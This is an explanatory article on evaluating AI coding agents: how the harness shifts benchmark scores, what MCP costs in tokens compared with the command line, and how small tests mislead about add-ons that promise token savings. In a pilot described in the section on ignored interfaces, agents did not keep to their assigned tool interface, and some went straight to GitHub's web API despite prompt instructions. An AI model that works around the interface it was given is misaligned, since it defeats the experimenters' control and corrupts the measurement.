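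The age of the models probably matters too. The widest leaderboard gaps involve models from 2025, and Epoch AI notes that the harness has a larger effect on weaker models. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.9 points higher on SWE-bench Verified in its developer's harness than in mini-SWE-agent. The difference was 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Harness as a Service*, the blogger danjcleary repeated a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 77% in Claude Code and 93% in the coding tool Cursor. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the two harnesses were 0.2 points apart.

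The controlled studies are better evidence of the effect of switching between mature, properly connected harnesses. The leaderboard gaps show how far apart scores can be when nobody has checked the conditions, as is usually the case when a reader compares two published numbers.

### A second harness changes the verdict on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran it with a standard harness, CORE-Agent, so that all models would face the same conditions. In late November 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then showed that the same model did far better in Claude Code. HAL spent three days checking the result and described it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

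| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 |

Opus 4.5 solved 16 more of the 45 tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. Each score comes from a single run, but random variation between runs would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks in Claude Code, which could easily be chance. The Opus 4.5 run cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, whose figures don't account for cache discounts.

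Carlini also found mistakes in the grading. HAL had run each paper's code three times to decide how far an agent's answer could be from the expected value. If all three runs gave the same number, the grader allowed no difference and rejected answers that were off only by rounding. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one reading. HAL re-marked Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, with two failures left, and HAL declared the benchmark solved.

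The increase from 42% to 95% overstates the effect of the harness, because the leaderboard shows the manual correction only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Strict graders may have rejected correct answers from other agents too. The fair comparison is between 42% and 78%, both under the original grading.

HAL's researchers didn't know why the new harness helped so much. They suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, now hindered Claude 4.5. The grading errors had been hard to notice when the benchmark was new and the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks.

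### One harness for all, the best for each, or full disclosure

HAL had chosen a common harness because it prevents anyone from improving a model's rank by spending more time on that model's harness, and it makes the test easier for other evaluators to repeat. Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models.

However, a shared harness may suit some models better than others. Opus 4.1 ranked above Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent but last of the four models in Claude Code. A harness can also become outdated as models improve. After the CORE-Bench result, HAL began considering whether to look for harnesses that work well with specific models.

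Testing each model in its best harness comes closer to what users get, and Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the strongest agents can do. But evaluators first have to find the best harness, which isn't always the model developer's own. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a DeepSeek model scored 4.4 points higher in DeepSeek's harness than in the neutral framework Inspect, but a GLM model scored 6.8 points lower in ZCode, its developer's harness. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) compared a shared harness with the developers' own on 20 combinations of model and task. The shared harness did better on 11 and the developers' own on the other nine.

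Which harness is best for a model also depends on the scoring rule. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the model Luna had its highest average score in Claude Code, but it fully completed more tasks, and at lower cost, in OpenClaw. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model can turn into optimising for the test. Reporting only a model's best score from several harnesses also inflates the result through luck, as with the leaderboard entries in the previous section. Harnesses also change quickly, and Liu and Han cite a finding that popular ones release more than two versions a day.

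Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in their May 2026 position paper that disclosure should be mandatory whichever approach an evaluator takes. A comparison of models should either use one specified harness or test every model in several and report how the scores vary. They divide the variance of the scores into three parts:

variance of scores = variance between models + variance between harnesses + interaction.

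The interaction is the part of the variance that depends on which model is paired with which harness. Suppose model A scores 60% in one harness and 50% in another, while model B scores 50% in the first and 60% in the second. The models have the same average and so do the harnesses, so all the variance is interaction. Testing in only one harness would give a clear ranking of the models, but the ranking would reverse in the other harness.

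The position paper also makes the stronger claim that on long tasks, the harness often matters as much as the choice between comparable leading models, or more. Part of its evidence is that the scores of six leading models span 4.9 points in one standard harness on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone gains 9.5 points in Claude Code. This comparison is biased towards the claim, because choosing models from the top of a leaderboard makes their scores close, and one model's gain may not be typical.

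The authors say that an experiment varying both models and harnesses could refute them, and Liu and Han's later results come close to one. Five of their models are roughly comparable, averaging between 39% and 53% on the hard tasks. The typical spread is about 6 points between these models within one harness and about 4 points between harnesses for one model, and luck could account for much of the spread between harnesses. For three mature harnesses on SWE-bench, this contradicts the stronger claim, though the harness might matter more on longer tasks. The case for disclosure still holds, since Qwen3.8-27B's 8-point loss in OpenCode would be hard to explain without knowing which harness produced the score.

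Disclosing the settings behind two scores is easy, but it doesn't make the scores comparable. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard lists the model, harness, version and effort level of every entry. On one measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 31.6% in Codex 0.153.3 at very high effort and 29.1% in Codex 0.159.2 at medium effort. Both the version and the effort changed, so a reader can't tell which of them caused the 2.5-point difference, or whether it was luck. Finding out would require changing one setting at a time and repeating the runs.

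## Comparing two tool interfaces, MCP and the command line

An agent can open a pull request on GitHub by running GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, as a developer would, or by calling a tool that GitHub publishes through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard that lets outside services offer tools to any compatible harness. Estimates of an agent's token use with MCP range from about 3 to 35 times its use with the command line.

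Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, tried to measure the difference in token use between the two interfaces by giving the same agents the same task with each. In thirteen like-for-like comparisons, the agent used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens with MCP as with the command line. Repeated trials showed that most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

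### Why tool descriptions cost so many tokens

A service publishes its tools through a program called an MCP server, which provides a catalogue of each tool's name, purpose and parameters. The model retains nothing between requests, so many harnesses resend the whole catalogue every time. In August 2025, Willison quoted an estimate of 55,000 tokens for the 93 tools on GitHub's server. A year later, Blocks (2026) measured about 26,000 for the full catalogue. At 26,000 tokens per request, an agent that makes 20 requests sends about 520,000 tokens of descriptions, mostly for tools it never uses. With the command line, the harness only has to describe a shell, because the model already learned to use `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, from its training data.

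Scalekit's *MCP is up to 32× more expensive than CLI* (2026) estimates that agents use 4 to 32 times as many tokens with MCP as with the command line. Scalekit, which sells login and access-control software for MCP, gave Claude Sonnet 4 five read-only tasks about a GitHub project, five times each. To find the project's language and licence, the agent used 1,365 tokens with the command line and 44,026 with MCP. To find the latest release and its dependencies, it used 8,750 with the command line and 37,402 with MCP. The ratio was much lower for the second task mainly because the command-line agent needed more tokens for it. Across the five tasks, MCP added between 29,000 and 73,000 tokens.

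MCP can also save tokens, because one tool call may replace several shell commands. Suppose a harness sends 22,000 tokens of instructions and built-in tool descriptions with every request, roughly what Claude Code sent in Alier Forment and colleagues' study. Adding an 11,000-token MCP catalogue would make each request 1.5 times as long, so MCP would break even if the agent needed a third fewer requests. In a minimal harness with 1,000 tokens of fixed text, the same catalogue would make each request twelve times as long. The effect of MCP therefore depends on the harness as well as on the model's choices.

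### One GitHub task in 54 configurations

The agent had to find an issue in a private repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit the change, open a pull request, and report how many files a directory contained. After each trial, the researchers checked the branch, the patched file and the pull request in the repository instead of relying on the agent's account, and compared the reported file count with the real one. They dropped a fifth check because resetting the repository gave the issue a new number each time, so no agent could pass it.

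The researchers used seven harnesses and five models. Claude Code, Codex, qwen-code, Hermes and OpenCode can connect to MCP servers, while pi and Tau can't. OpenAI hosted GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic hosted Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers ran the other two models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B, on their own hardware. In the MCP trials, the harness connected to GitHub's official server, which offered 44 tools. The command-line trials used no MCP server.

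Nearly all requests went through a *proxy*, which relayed them from the harness to the model and counted tokens. Its count included tokens used by any sub-agents, which a harness might leave out of its own total.

The 27 combinations of harness and model, each with two interfaces, make 54 configurations. Eight were impossible because pi and Tau don't support MCP. The researchers tried each of the other 46 once, and 40 of these trials completed the task. They later repeated each configuration that used a local model three times, which added 70 trials, 61 of which completed the task. Their comparisons of token use count only input tokens and only completed trials.

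In 13 cases, the same model in the same harness completed the task with both interfaces. The median ratio of MCP tokens to command-line tokens in these cases is 0.93. Nine ratios lie between 0.61 and 1.30. The other four are 0.43 for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, 1.79 for OpenCode with GLM-5.2, 2.27 for Codex with GLM-5.2, and 29.06 for Codex with Qwen3.6-27B.

In that last case, the model repeated itself and made 108 tool calls instead of 16. It also used about 22,400 input tokens per call instead of 5,200, because each request included the tool catalogue and a growing conversation. The 29-fold difference in total input tokens therefore reflects the model's repetition as well as the size of the catalogue.

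### Why the limit is about twofold

Alier Forment and colleagues checked how much a single trial can be trusted by comparing repeated trials of the same configuration. For each of 21 configurations, they divided the highest token count by the lowest. The ratio was typically 1.5 and reached 5.4 at most. They concluded that the study can't distinguish a difference smaller than about twofold from ordinary variation.

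The power formula from the section on SWE-bench Verified leads to almost the same limit. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, so let σ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of a trial's token count. Among three values drawn from a normal distribution, the typical gap between the largest and the smallest is 1.59σ. The logarithm of 1.51, the unrounded figure, is 0.41, so

σ ≈ 0.41 / 1.59 ≈ 0.26.

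The logarithm of the ratio between two single trials then has a standard deviation of σ√2, or 0.37. To be statistically significant, the ratio must exceed

e^(1.96 · 0.37) ≈ 2.05,

or fall below 1/2.05, which is 0.49. A real difference would have to be even larger, about 2.8-fold, for one trial of each interface to detect it 80% of the time. Smaller differences need more trials:

| Real difference in tokens | Trials needed with each interface |
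|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 |
| 1.5-fold | 7 |
| 1.2-fold | 32 |
| 1.1-fold | 117 |

The calculation assumes that all configurations vary equally, which they don't. A hosted model in Hermes used 3.6 times as many tokens in one trial as in another with the same setup.

Three of the thirteen ratios lie outside the range from 0.49 to 2.05. With thirteen comparisons, one ratio could easily fall outside it by chance, so the ratios of 0.43 and 2.27 are weak evidence taken separately. Codex, however, probably does use more tokens with MCP on this task, since it did so in all four of its pairs. Two of those pairs, with GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, were excluded from the thirteen because Codex failed with MCP, but the failed trials had already used 2.3 and 4.6 times as many tokens as the successful command-line trials.

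The twofold limit applies to a single pair. Over thirteen pairs, random variation partly averages out, and the study could detect a change of about 22% if MCP changed token use by the same factor everywhere. The results rule out a uniform threefold increase. If the true ratio were 3, a pair would show a ratio of 1.3 or less only about 1% of the time, but ten of the thirteen pairs did.

### Many answers from the same data

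The effect of MCP on tokens varies so much between configurations that the choice of summary determines the answer. All of these figures come from the first set of trials:

| Summary | MCP tokens divided by command-line tokens |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the 13 ratios | 0.43 |
| Claude Code, median of each interface | 0.57 |
| Median of the 13 ratios | 0.93 |
| Five harnesses together, median of each interface | 1.6 |
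| Mean of the 13 ratios | about 3.2 |
| Codex, median of each interface | 16 |
| Highest of the 13 ratios | 29 |

A team that used only Codex could accurately report a 16-fold penalty, while a team that used only Claude Code could report a saving of 43%. If people are more likely to publish or repeat dramatic numbers, the figures people see will be more extreme than the typical case. The mean of 3.2 is hardly more informative, because it would be about 1 without the single ratio of 29.

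The highest published estimate is also the hardest to check. MindStudio's *MCP Servers Use 35x More Tokens Than CLI Tools* attributes its figure to a benchmark but doesn't say who ran it, on which tasks or with which model.

Experiments also disagree about which interface uses more tokens. In *MCP vs CLI Is the Wrong Fight*, Mao and Pradhan (2026) report that agents used 2.9 times as many tokens with the command line as with MCP. Their company, Smithery, hosts MCP servers. They generated their command-line program automatically, so the agents first had to look up its commands, whereas Scalekit's agents could use the familiar `gh`. Both results could therefore be correct for the command-line programs that each company tested.

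In *MCP vs. CLI*, Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) compared MCP and the command line using the same underlying tools for both. On 50 long office tasks with at least four trials each, Claude Opus 4.8 used 42% fewer tokens with MCP than with the command line, while GPT-5.5 used 44% more. They attribute the reversal to the harness. Claude Code saves large MCP outputs to files, but the OpenAI Agents SDK, which ran GPT-5.5, resends them to the model with later requests.

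In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) also kept the available operations identical. They tested six models in a simulated household, a web shop and a set of science exercises. The token ratios for the 18 combinations of model and environment range from 0.58 to 1.23, and MCP used fewer tokens in ten of them. The penalty in the early estimates seems to disappear without a large catalogue of unused tools.

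### A 20-fold difference between harnesses

The harness made a much larger difference than the interface. Over all completed trials, the median token count was 14,660 for pi and 288,808 for qwen-code, a factor of 20. These medians combine different models and interfaces. The input tokens for a single model, GLM-5.2, allow a cleaner comparison:

| Harness | Command line | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 13,588 | not supported |
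| Tau | 15,502 | not supported |
| OpenCode | 73,486 | 131,649 |
| Hermes | 74,755 | 45,875 |
| Codex | 102,031 | 231,797 |
| Claude Code | 278,455 | 260,170 |
| qwen-code | 322,868 | task not completed |

On the command line alone, qwen-code used 24 times as many tokens as pi, far above the twofold limit and also above the 5.4-fold spread of the least consistent configuration. With Qwen3.6-27B, token use varied about 18-fold among the harnesses that completed the task. The paper's 139-fold difference for that model is between Tau on the command line and Codex using MCP, so it combines the effects of harness and interface.

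The trials don't show that MCP support causes the higher token use of the harnesses that have it. No MCP server was connected in the command-line trials, so the tool catalogue can't explain the difference there. Token use also varied more than fourfold among the five harnesses that support MCP. The other two, pi and Tau, are deliberately minimal and differ from those five in many ways besides lacking MCP. The researchers didn't test those differences separately, which would require adding MCP support to pi, or removing it from Claude Code, and leaving everything else unchanged.

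The short task also makes the gap look larger than it would be on longer work. If an agent can finish with 14,000 tokens, much of that total is the fixed text that the harness sends with every request. That text would be a smaller share of the total on a task that needs millions of tokens of code and test output.

How a harness delivers the tool catalogue may also affect token use. Hermes sends descriptions of seven tools with each request, and two of those tools let the model look up and call any of GitHub's 44 tools. The other four harnesses send descriptions of all 44. The median completed MCP trial used 70,836 tokens with Hermes and 216,986 with the others. Only Hermes loads the descriptions on demand, so something else in its design could also explain this threefold difference.

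### Agents that ignored the assigned interface

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran 21 trials on a public repository with GitHub's MCP server connected. According to the tool-call records, only six agents used the MCP tools exclusively, six used only the shell, six used both, and three called no tools. In four trials the agent bypassed both interfaces and sent requests directly to GitHub's web API. Telling the agents in the prompt which interface to use made little difference.

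If the researchers had labelled all 21 trials "MCP", they would have measured an unknown mixture of MCP and shell use. They argue that this mistake makes MCP look cheaper than it is, but that isn't certain. An agent that ignores its MCP tools still sends their descriptions with every request, and it also has to run extra shell commands.

The main experiment separated the credentials. In the MCP trials, only the MCP server could log in to GitHub, and any attempt to use `gh` failed visibly. All 25 command-line trials with recorded tool calls then used only the command line. Of the 17 MCP trials with records, 11 used only MCP tools, four also used other tools, and two never called an MCP tool. Some shell use is reasonable in a task that involves editing a file, but the two trials without MCP calls can't be used to measure the cost of using MCP.

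Whether an agent prefers MCP or the command line also depends on the setup. When Hou and colleagues offered both, the models almost always chose MCP. An evaluator therefore can't predict how much an agent will use each interface and has to check the recorded calls in every trial, including the successful ones.

### A wrong credential that looked like a weak protocol

Separating the credentials made another fault harder to notice. In one configuration file, the researchers had written a variable's name without the brackets the harness needed to replace it with the stored credential. The MCP server therefore started normally but tried to log in with the variable's name, and GitHub refused every request.

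The trial looked like an ordinary failure. The harness sent the full catalogue, the agent called MCP tools, and it completed part of the task at a plausible cost. The records contained no error message, and only the agent's closing message mentioned the variable.

The faulty configuration was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, the most expensive model in the study. When it was counted as a failure, incomplete trials made up more than 40% of MCP spending. After the researchers corrected the credential, the agent completed the task in all three trials, and that share fell to 12.9%. The corrected configuration has the lowest of the thirteen ratios, 0.43.

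Failed trials accounted for 12.9% of spending with MCP and 2.2% with the command line, but the 12.9% figure is fragile. Three of 19 trials failed with each interface. The MCP failures cost $0.41 in total and the command-line failures $0.06, mainly because they involved different models. In the repeated trials, 25 of 29 succeeded with each interface.

Repeating the faulty trial would not have exposed the problem, because a wrong credential fails every time. Qwen-code with GLM-5.2 also failed all four attempts with MCP. The researchers suggest that such a consistent failure may be structural, but a configuration error would look the same. A harmless test request to GitHub before each trial would rule out a bad credential. It would also be fairer than checking for faults only after a failure, because a fault that makes a trial cheaper without stopping it is likely to go unnoticed.

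Scalekit reported that seven of its 25 MCP trials failed, all because the connection to GitHub's server timed out, and summarised the result as 72% reliability. MindStudio, which may have taken the number from Scalekit, gives the same figure but attributes it to harder tasks. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether the failures came from the network, the model or the protocol.

The proxy may also have affected the results. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code normally loads MCP tool descriptions on demand, but it turns this off when a user sends its requests to a custom address, because most proxies don't pass on the data this feature needs. The researchers connected their proxy this way, and Claude Code sent all 44 GitHub tool descriptions with each request. The two Claude Sonnet 5 configurations used a subscription account, which bypassed the proxy. On-demand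 loading could therefore help explain why MCP saved so much with Claude Sonnet 5 and so little with GLM-5.2, though the models also differed. Another version of the documentation describes on-demand loading as the default with such proxies too, so repeating the experiment with a newer Claude Code could give a different ratio.

### One task and mostly single trials

GitHub has both an official MCP server and a mature command-line program, `gh`, that models know well. An agent doesn't need MCP for this task, since pi and Tau succeeded without it, but many services have no equivalent of `gh`. The task also has a fixed length. Hou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded more often with the command line when it had to search many records, and more often with MCP on precise lookups and updates.

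Claude Sonnet 5 ran only in Claude Code, so it is unclear how much of its high token count came from the harness. The repeated trials covered the two local models, while most configurations with hosted models ran only once, so the twofold limit may be too low for hosted models.

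## Small tests of add-ons that promise to save tokens

Developers often judge add-ons by a handful of trials, but an agent's token use varies so much from trial to trial that a useless add-on can easily seem to save 20%. Some add-ons are *code-search servers*, which index a project so that the agent can look up a function without reading whole files. Others are *output compressors*, which shorten what a command prints before the model reads it, or *skill files*, which give the model written instructions, such as how to use a library or when to keep code short. Their makers advertise savings of up to 98%, but in the larger tests by other people, the effect on cost ranged from a 10% saving to a 61% increase.

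### What an advertised saving refers to

The advertised figure often describes a single lookup or command. *95% Token Reduction, 96% Precision*, by the maker of the code-search server jCodeMunch, compares the number of tokens in the server's answers with the number in all the project's source files. An agent would rarely read all those files to answer one question, though the maker argues that real agents use even more tokens than this baseline because they reread files.

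Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues (2026) report in *Codebase-Memory* that their own server cut token use from 10,000 per question to about 1,000 across 31 projects. But the agents only answered questions about code and didn't change any. Their answers scored 83%, against 92% for an agent that searched the files in the ordinary way, and the paper's first author did the grading. Unblocked's *Same Prompt, Same Model, Different Context* reports a 42% saving on a whole task, but this comes from one trial with the company's server and one without.

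Saving tokens in one tool call, saving tokens over a whole task and saving money are three different things. Suppose a compressor cuts a tool's output from 10,000 tokens to 2,000, and the agent makes 20 more model calls after the first one that includes this output. The harness resends the conversation with each call, so the compressor saves 8,000 tokens in each of the 21 calls. A developer's blog post, *Cutting LLM Token Costs with rtk, headroom, and caveman*, lists Claude Opus 4.8's prices per million tokens as $5 for ordinary input, $6.25 for writing to the prompt cache, $0.50 for reading from it, and $25 for output.

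| Quantity | Saving |
|---|---|
| Tokens in the tool call | 8,000 of 10,000, or 80% |
| Tokens over a task that processes 4 million | 168,000, or 4% |
| Money, if every token cost the ordinary input price | $0.84 |
| Money with caching | $0.13 |

That $0.13 saving can easily disappear if the shortened output leaves out something the agent needs, because the agent may make two more calls to find it. If the conversation has 100,000 cached tokens and the agent writes 500 tokens per call, those two calls cost about $0.125.

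### Compressors in recorded sessions and live trials

The same developer replayed 500 of their own Claude Code sessions, which had used 614 million tokens and cost $926. Two compressors, Headroom and rtk, and the skill file caveman would together have saved 3.7% of that cost. rtk removed up to 99% of material that suits it, such as a long list of search results. But 78% of the tool output in these sessions never passed through rtk, mostly because Claude Code reads files with a built-in tool that rtk can't intercept. The figures for rtk and caveman are estimates based on typical reduction rates.

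A replay can't show whether an agent behaves differently when it sees less. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested this by running Claude Code live on 103 tasks, with three Claude models and 712 trials per setup. It also included RTK-ML, an experimental extension of rtk that compresses more aggressively.

| Add-on | Change in tool-output tokens | Change in cost | 95% interval for cost |
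|---|---|---|---|
| rtk | −1.3% | −2.7% | −5.6% to −0.1% |
| RTK-ML | −38.4% | +6.8% | +2.8% to +11.3% |
| Headroom | not measured | +48.4% | +42.3% to +55.0% |

RTK-ML removed far more text than rtk and still raised the bill. Tool output accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38% of it could save little more than 1%. Meanwhile, the agents took about 5% more turns. The harness's fixed instructions and tool descriptions, which RTK-ML doesn't change, made up 75% of the bill.

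The typical task took only four or five turns, which leaves little output to compress. But Weinberger and Hozez also report 529 longer sessions with an earlier build of rtk. In those sessions too, rtk made no clear difference and Headroom raised the cost by 61%.

The replay had shown a 2.8% saving from Headroom. The contradiction may arise because Headroom works as a proxy between Claude Code and the model. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) found that Claude Code sends about 17,000 more tokens of tool descriptions per turn through any proxy. The replay only ran Headroom's compressor on saved outputs, so these extra tokens could not appear in its results. Weinberger and Hozez couldn't inspect Headroom's internal workings and don't offer a cause.

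### What five tasks can prove

Much of the independent evidence comes from individuals who ran far fewer trials. In June 2026, Baumgartner tested four tools with advertised token savings of 60 to 98%, or tenfold, on five tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using three models and twelve conditions. No tool saved tokens robustly across the models. The best condition was a short prompt asking the agent to be frugal, which saved about 9%.

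An exact *sign-flip test* shows how much five tasks can establish. For each task, the analyst subtracts the tokens used without the tool from the tokens used with it. If the tool has no effect, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Five differences have 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations of signs. The analyst calculates the average difference for each combination, and the p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average.

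If the tool saved tokens on all five tasks, two of the 32 combinations are as extreme as the result, one with five minus signs and one with five plus signs. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the savings are.

| Tasks | Combinations of signs | Smallest possible two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

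Running each task more times makes the five differences more precise but doesn't lower this limit. A t-test can give a smaller p-value, but it assumes the differences are normally distributed, and five are too few to check that.

Testing many conditions also makes false positives more likely. A useless tool has a 1 in 32 chance of saving tokens on all five tasks. Twelve conditions on each of three models give more than 30 comparisons with a baseline, so chance alone should produce about one such result. The 9% is also probably too high because it is the best of many results.

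Another developer's test of the code-search server codedb shows how unstable such results are. The agent worked on five tasks with and without codedb, once or twice each, and the developer then repeated the whole set to see whether the results would hold. These are the changes in token use with codedb:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the callers of a Python function | −8.7% | +10.3% |
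| Trace the structure of a Dart widget | −25.9% | +0.1% |
| Follow a process across modules | −29.6% | +21.4% |
| Check configuration values in TypeScript | +16.0% | −18.5% |
| Find a timing bug in Python | −0.6% | −24.2% |
| Average | −9.8% | −2.2% |

The change in token use switched sign between rounds for four of the five tasks. In round 1, 10 of the 32 possible sign combinations give an average at least as far from zero as −9.8%, so p is 0.31. In round 2, p is 0.88. Someone who stopped after the first round could have reported savings of more than a quarter on two kinds of task. The developer noted that token use without codedb varied twofold for identical prompts, blamed the small sample, and asked codedb's maker for advice on method.

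A test on five tasks can still cast doubt on a claim of very large savings. JetBrains' *Does “rtk” skill really cut agent tokens by 60–90%?* (2026) reports that identical trials of the same task differed in cost by a median of 22%. With that much noise, if five tasks are each run once with a tool and once without it, the average difference in cost has a standard deviation of about 13%. A real saving of 60% would stand out clearly, but reliably detecting a real saving of 9% would take about 77 tasks.

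### An add-on that never ran

The makers of CodeGraph, another code-search server, tested it on seven projects and reported 71% fewer tool calls, 57% fewer tokens and 35% lower cost. An independent developer then tried it on Hono, a web framework with about 280 source files. The first "CodeGraph" trials actually ran without CodeGraph, because a missing configuration option had kept the server from connecting and Claude Code continued without it. The differences between these trials and the ordinary ones were small enough to look believable.

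For the second attempt, the developer checked the connection in every trial and recorded which tools the agent called. Claude Opus 4.8 answered each of five questions about Hono four times with CodeGraph and four times without it. With CodeGraph, tool calls fell by 55% and tokens outside the cache by 23%, but the cost rose by 7%. Each lookup returned a large block of text, which stayed in the conversation and added to the cost of every later call.

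This isn't good evidence that CodeGraph costs more, because the test had only five questions. Three cost more with CodeGraph and two cost less, and the sign-flip test gives p = 0.63. Tool calls fell on all five, which is the strongest result five questions can give. But that slightly overstates the evidence, because one question was a plain text search for which the agent never used CodeGraph.

Accidentally running an add-on in the baseline, the opposite mistake, also hides its effect. The makers of ponytail, a skill file that tells agents to write less code, discovered that their benchmark loaded it in every trial, including those meant to run without it. Such errors can be found only by checking a record of each trial, as with the agents that ignored their assigned interface in the GitHub experiment.

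### Ten tasks, then about eighty

In July 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, published three tests of add-ons meant to save tokens. *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) tests caveman, an add-on that makes the model's replies terse, and *Ponytail Skill for Claude Code* (2026) tests ponytail. All three used Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and compared the same tasks with and without the add-on, starting with ten tasks and ending with about eighty.

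| Add-on | Advertised | Ten tasks, one trial each | Full test | Pairs in the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caveman | 65% fewer output tokens | 29.5% fewer | 8.5% fewer | 82 |
| rtk, low effort | 60–90% fewer tokens | Cost 35% higher | Cost 7.6% higher | 80 |
| rtk, high effort | 60–90% fewer tokens | | Cost unchanged | 71 |
| ponytail | 20% lower cost | Cost 9.6% higher | Cost 10.3% lower | 80 |

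The ten-task results were all misleading. They exaggerated caveman's saving and rtk's penalty, and had the wrong sign for ponytail. Ponytail's saving is reasonably well supported (p = 0.004), although one way of calculating the confidence interval gives a range that just reaches zero.

A single trial can also change whether an add-on appears to save money. In the full caveman test, the trials with the skill file cost $40.60 in total and those without it cost $36.39, a 12% increase. One trial with the skill file grew past the length at which the model's price goes up and cost $8.29, while the same task cost $0.33 without it. Excluding that pair, the skill file reduced the total cost by 10%. JetBrains therefore compares the median change per task.

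The counter built into rtk showed 96.2 million tokens saved over the low-effort test, even though the typical task became more expensive. When an agent printed a 1.2-megabyte file, for example, rtk recorded 320,000 tokens saved, but without rtk, Claude Code would have cut the output to a few thousand tokens anyway.

JetBrains measured a small penalty for rtk, while Weinberger and Hozez measured a small saving. The two tests used different tasks and versions, and Weinberger and Hozez's saving could have been zero on the tasks they set aside as a final check. Both measured effects were within about 10% of zero, far from 60%.

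All the savings came from written instructions (caveman, ponytail and Baumgartner's short prompt). Tests of more elaborate tools could therefore include a plain request to be frugal as a third condition, since there is little reason to install a tool that saves no more than the request does.

### Skill files and undetected effects

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the sign-flip test to find out whether skill files help agents write correct code. The researchers matched 98 public skills with real projects. For each skill, a model wrote ten programming requirements that the skill should help with, and tests to check them. Four agents attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of attempts. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.4-mini or Kimi-K2.6, and Claude Code with Kimi-K2.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

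A trial's score is the share of tests it passes. For each requirement, Han and colleagues averaged the difference over the four agents, then applied the sign-flip test to the ten averages. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 (94%) had no detectable effect. The mean score was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them.

Han and colleagues label the 92 skills "ineffective" but warn that the label means only that tests on ten requirements revealed no effect. For example, a skill with templates for automated builds lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 23 points. The agent copied a folder name from the skill's template instead of using the one in the task, so the tests couldn't find its files. This happened on three of the ten requirements, which accounted for the whole loss. When only three differences matter, the sign-flip test can't give a p-value much below 2/8, or 0.25. The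 skill therefore counts as "ineffective" for this agent, even though we know how it lowered the score.

The six significant results also need caution, because 98 tests at the 5% threshold would produce up to about five false positives even if no skill had any effect. Four of the six effects are smaller than 5 points and could well be luck. The other two are more convincing because the score changed in the same direction with all four agents. A skill for the configuration library Viper raised the score by 17.7 points. All 40 trials with the skill used the required library, compared with 20 of 40 without it. A skill about asynchronous Python code lowered the score by 17.0 points.

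With Kimi-K2.6, the measured effect of 40 of the 98 skills changed sign between Codex and Claude Code. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that a skill's value depends on the harness. But if most effects are close to zero, chance alone would reverse the sign of nearly half of them. One trial per condition is too few to tell which explanation is right.

Han and colleagues loaded each skill explicitly, but an agent left to itself may never open one. JetBrains installed ponytail without forcing it on, and the agent used it in none of ten sessions. In *Cortex*, Giampieri (2026) found that agents opened newly written skills in none of 198 attempts when Claude Code listed them on every turn, and in 28 of 66 when it listed them only for relevant files. Giampieri also measured one set of instruction files twice on the same tasks, and the two pass rates differed by 3.3 points.

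### Different results on two colleagues' machines

Developers often test add-ons on their own computers, where unrecorded settings can change the result. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), by Waldek Mastykarz, describes several of these settings that can give two colleagues different scores for the same test.

The operating system can affect an agent's results. Agents usually work in PowerShell on Windows and in bash or zsh on a Mac or Linux. According to Mastykarz, models are trained on far more bash than PowerShell and recover from errors more reliably in bash. When Microsoft ran the same prompts on Windows and Linux with four models, several chose .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Naming the language in the prompt would have prevented this.

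Folder and user names can affect an agent's behavior because they appear in file paths and error messages. Microsoft tested whether an agent would choose its Azure cloud service unprompted, on a machine where the user was called "azureuser". The agent chose Azure, and the team couldn't tell whether the name had influenced it. Microsoft also saw agents skip login checks and simplify error handling in folders with names like "poc" (proof of concept) or "test".

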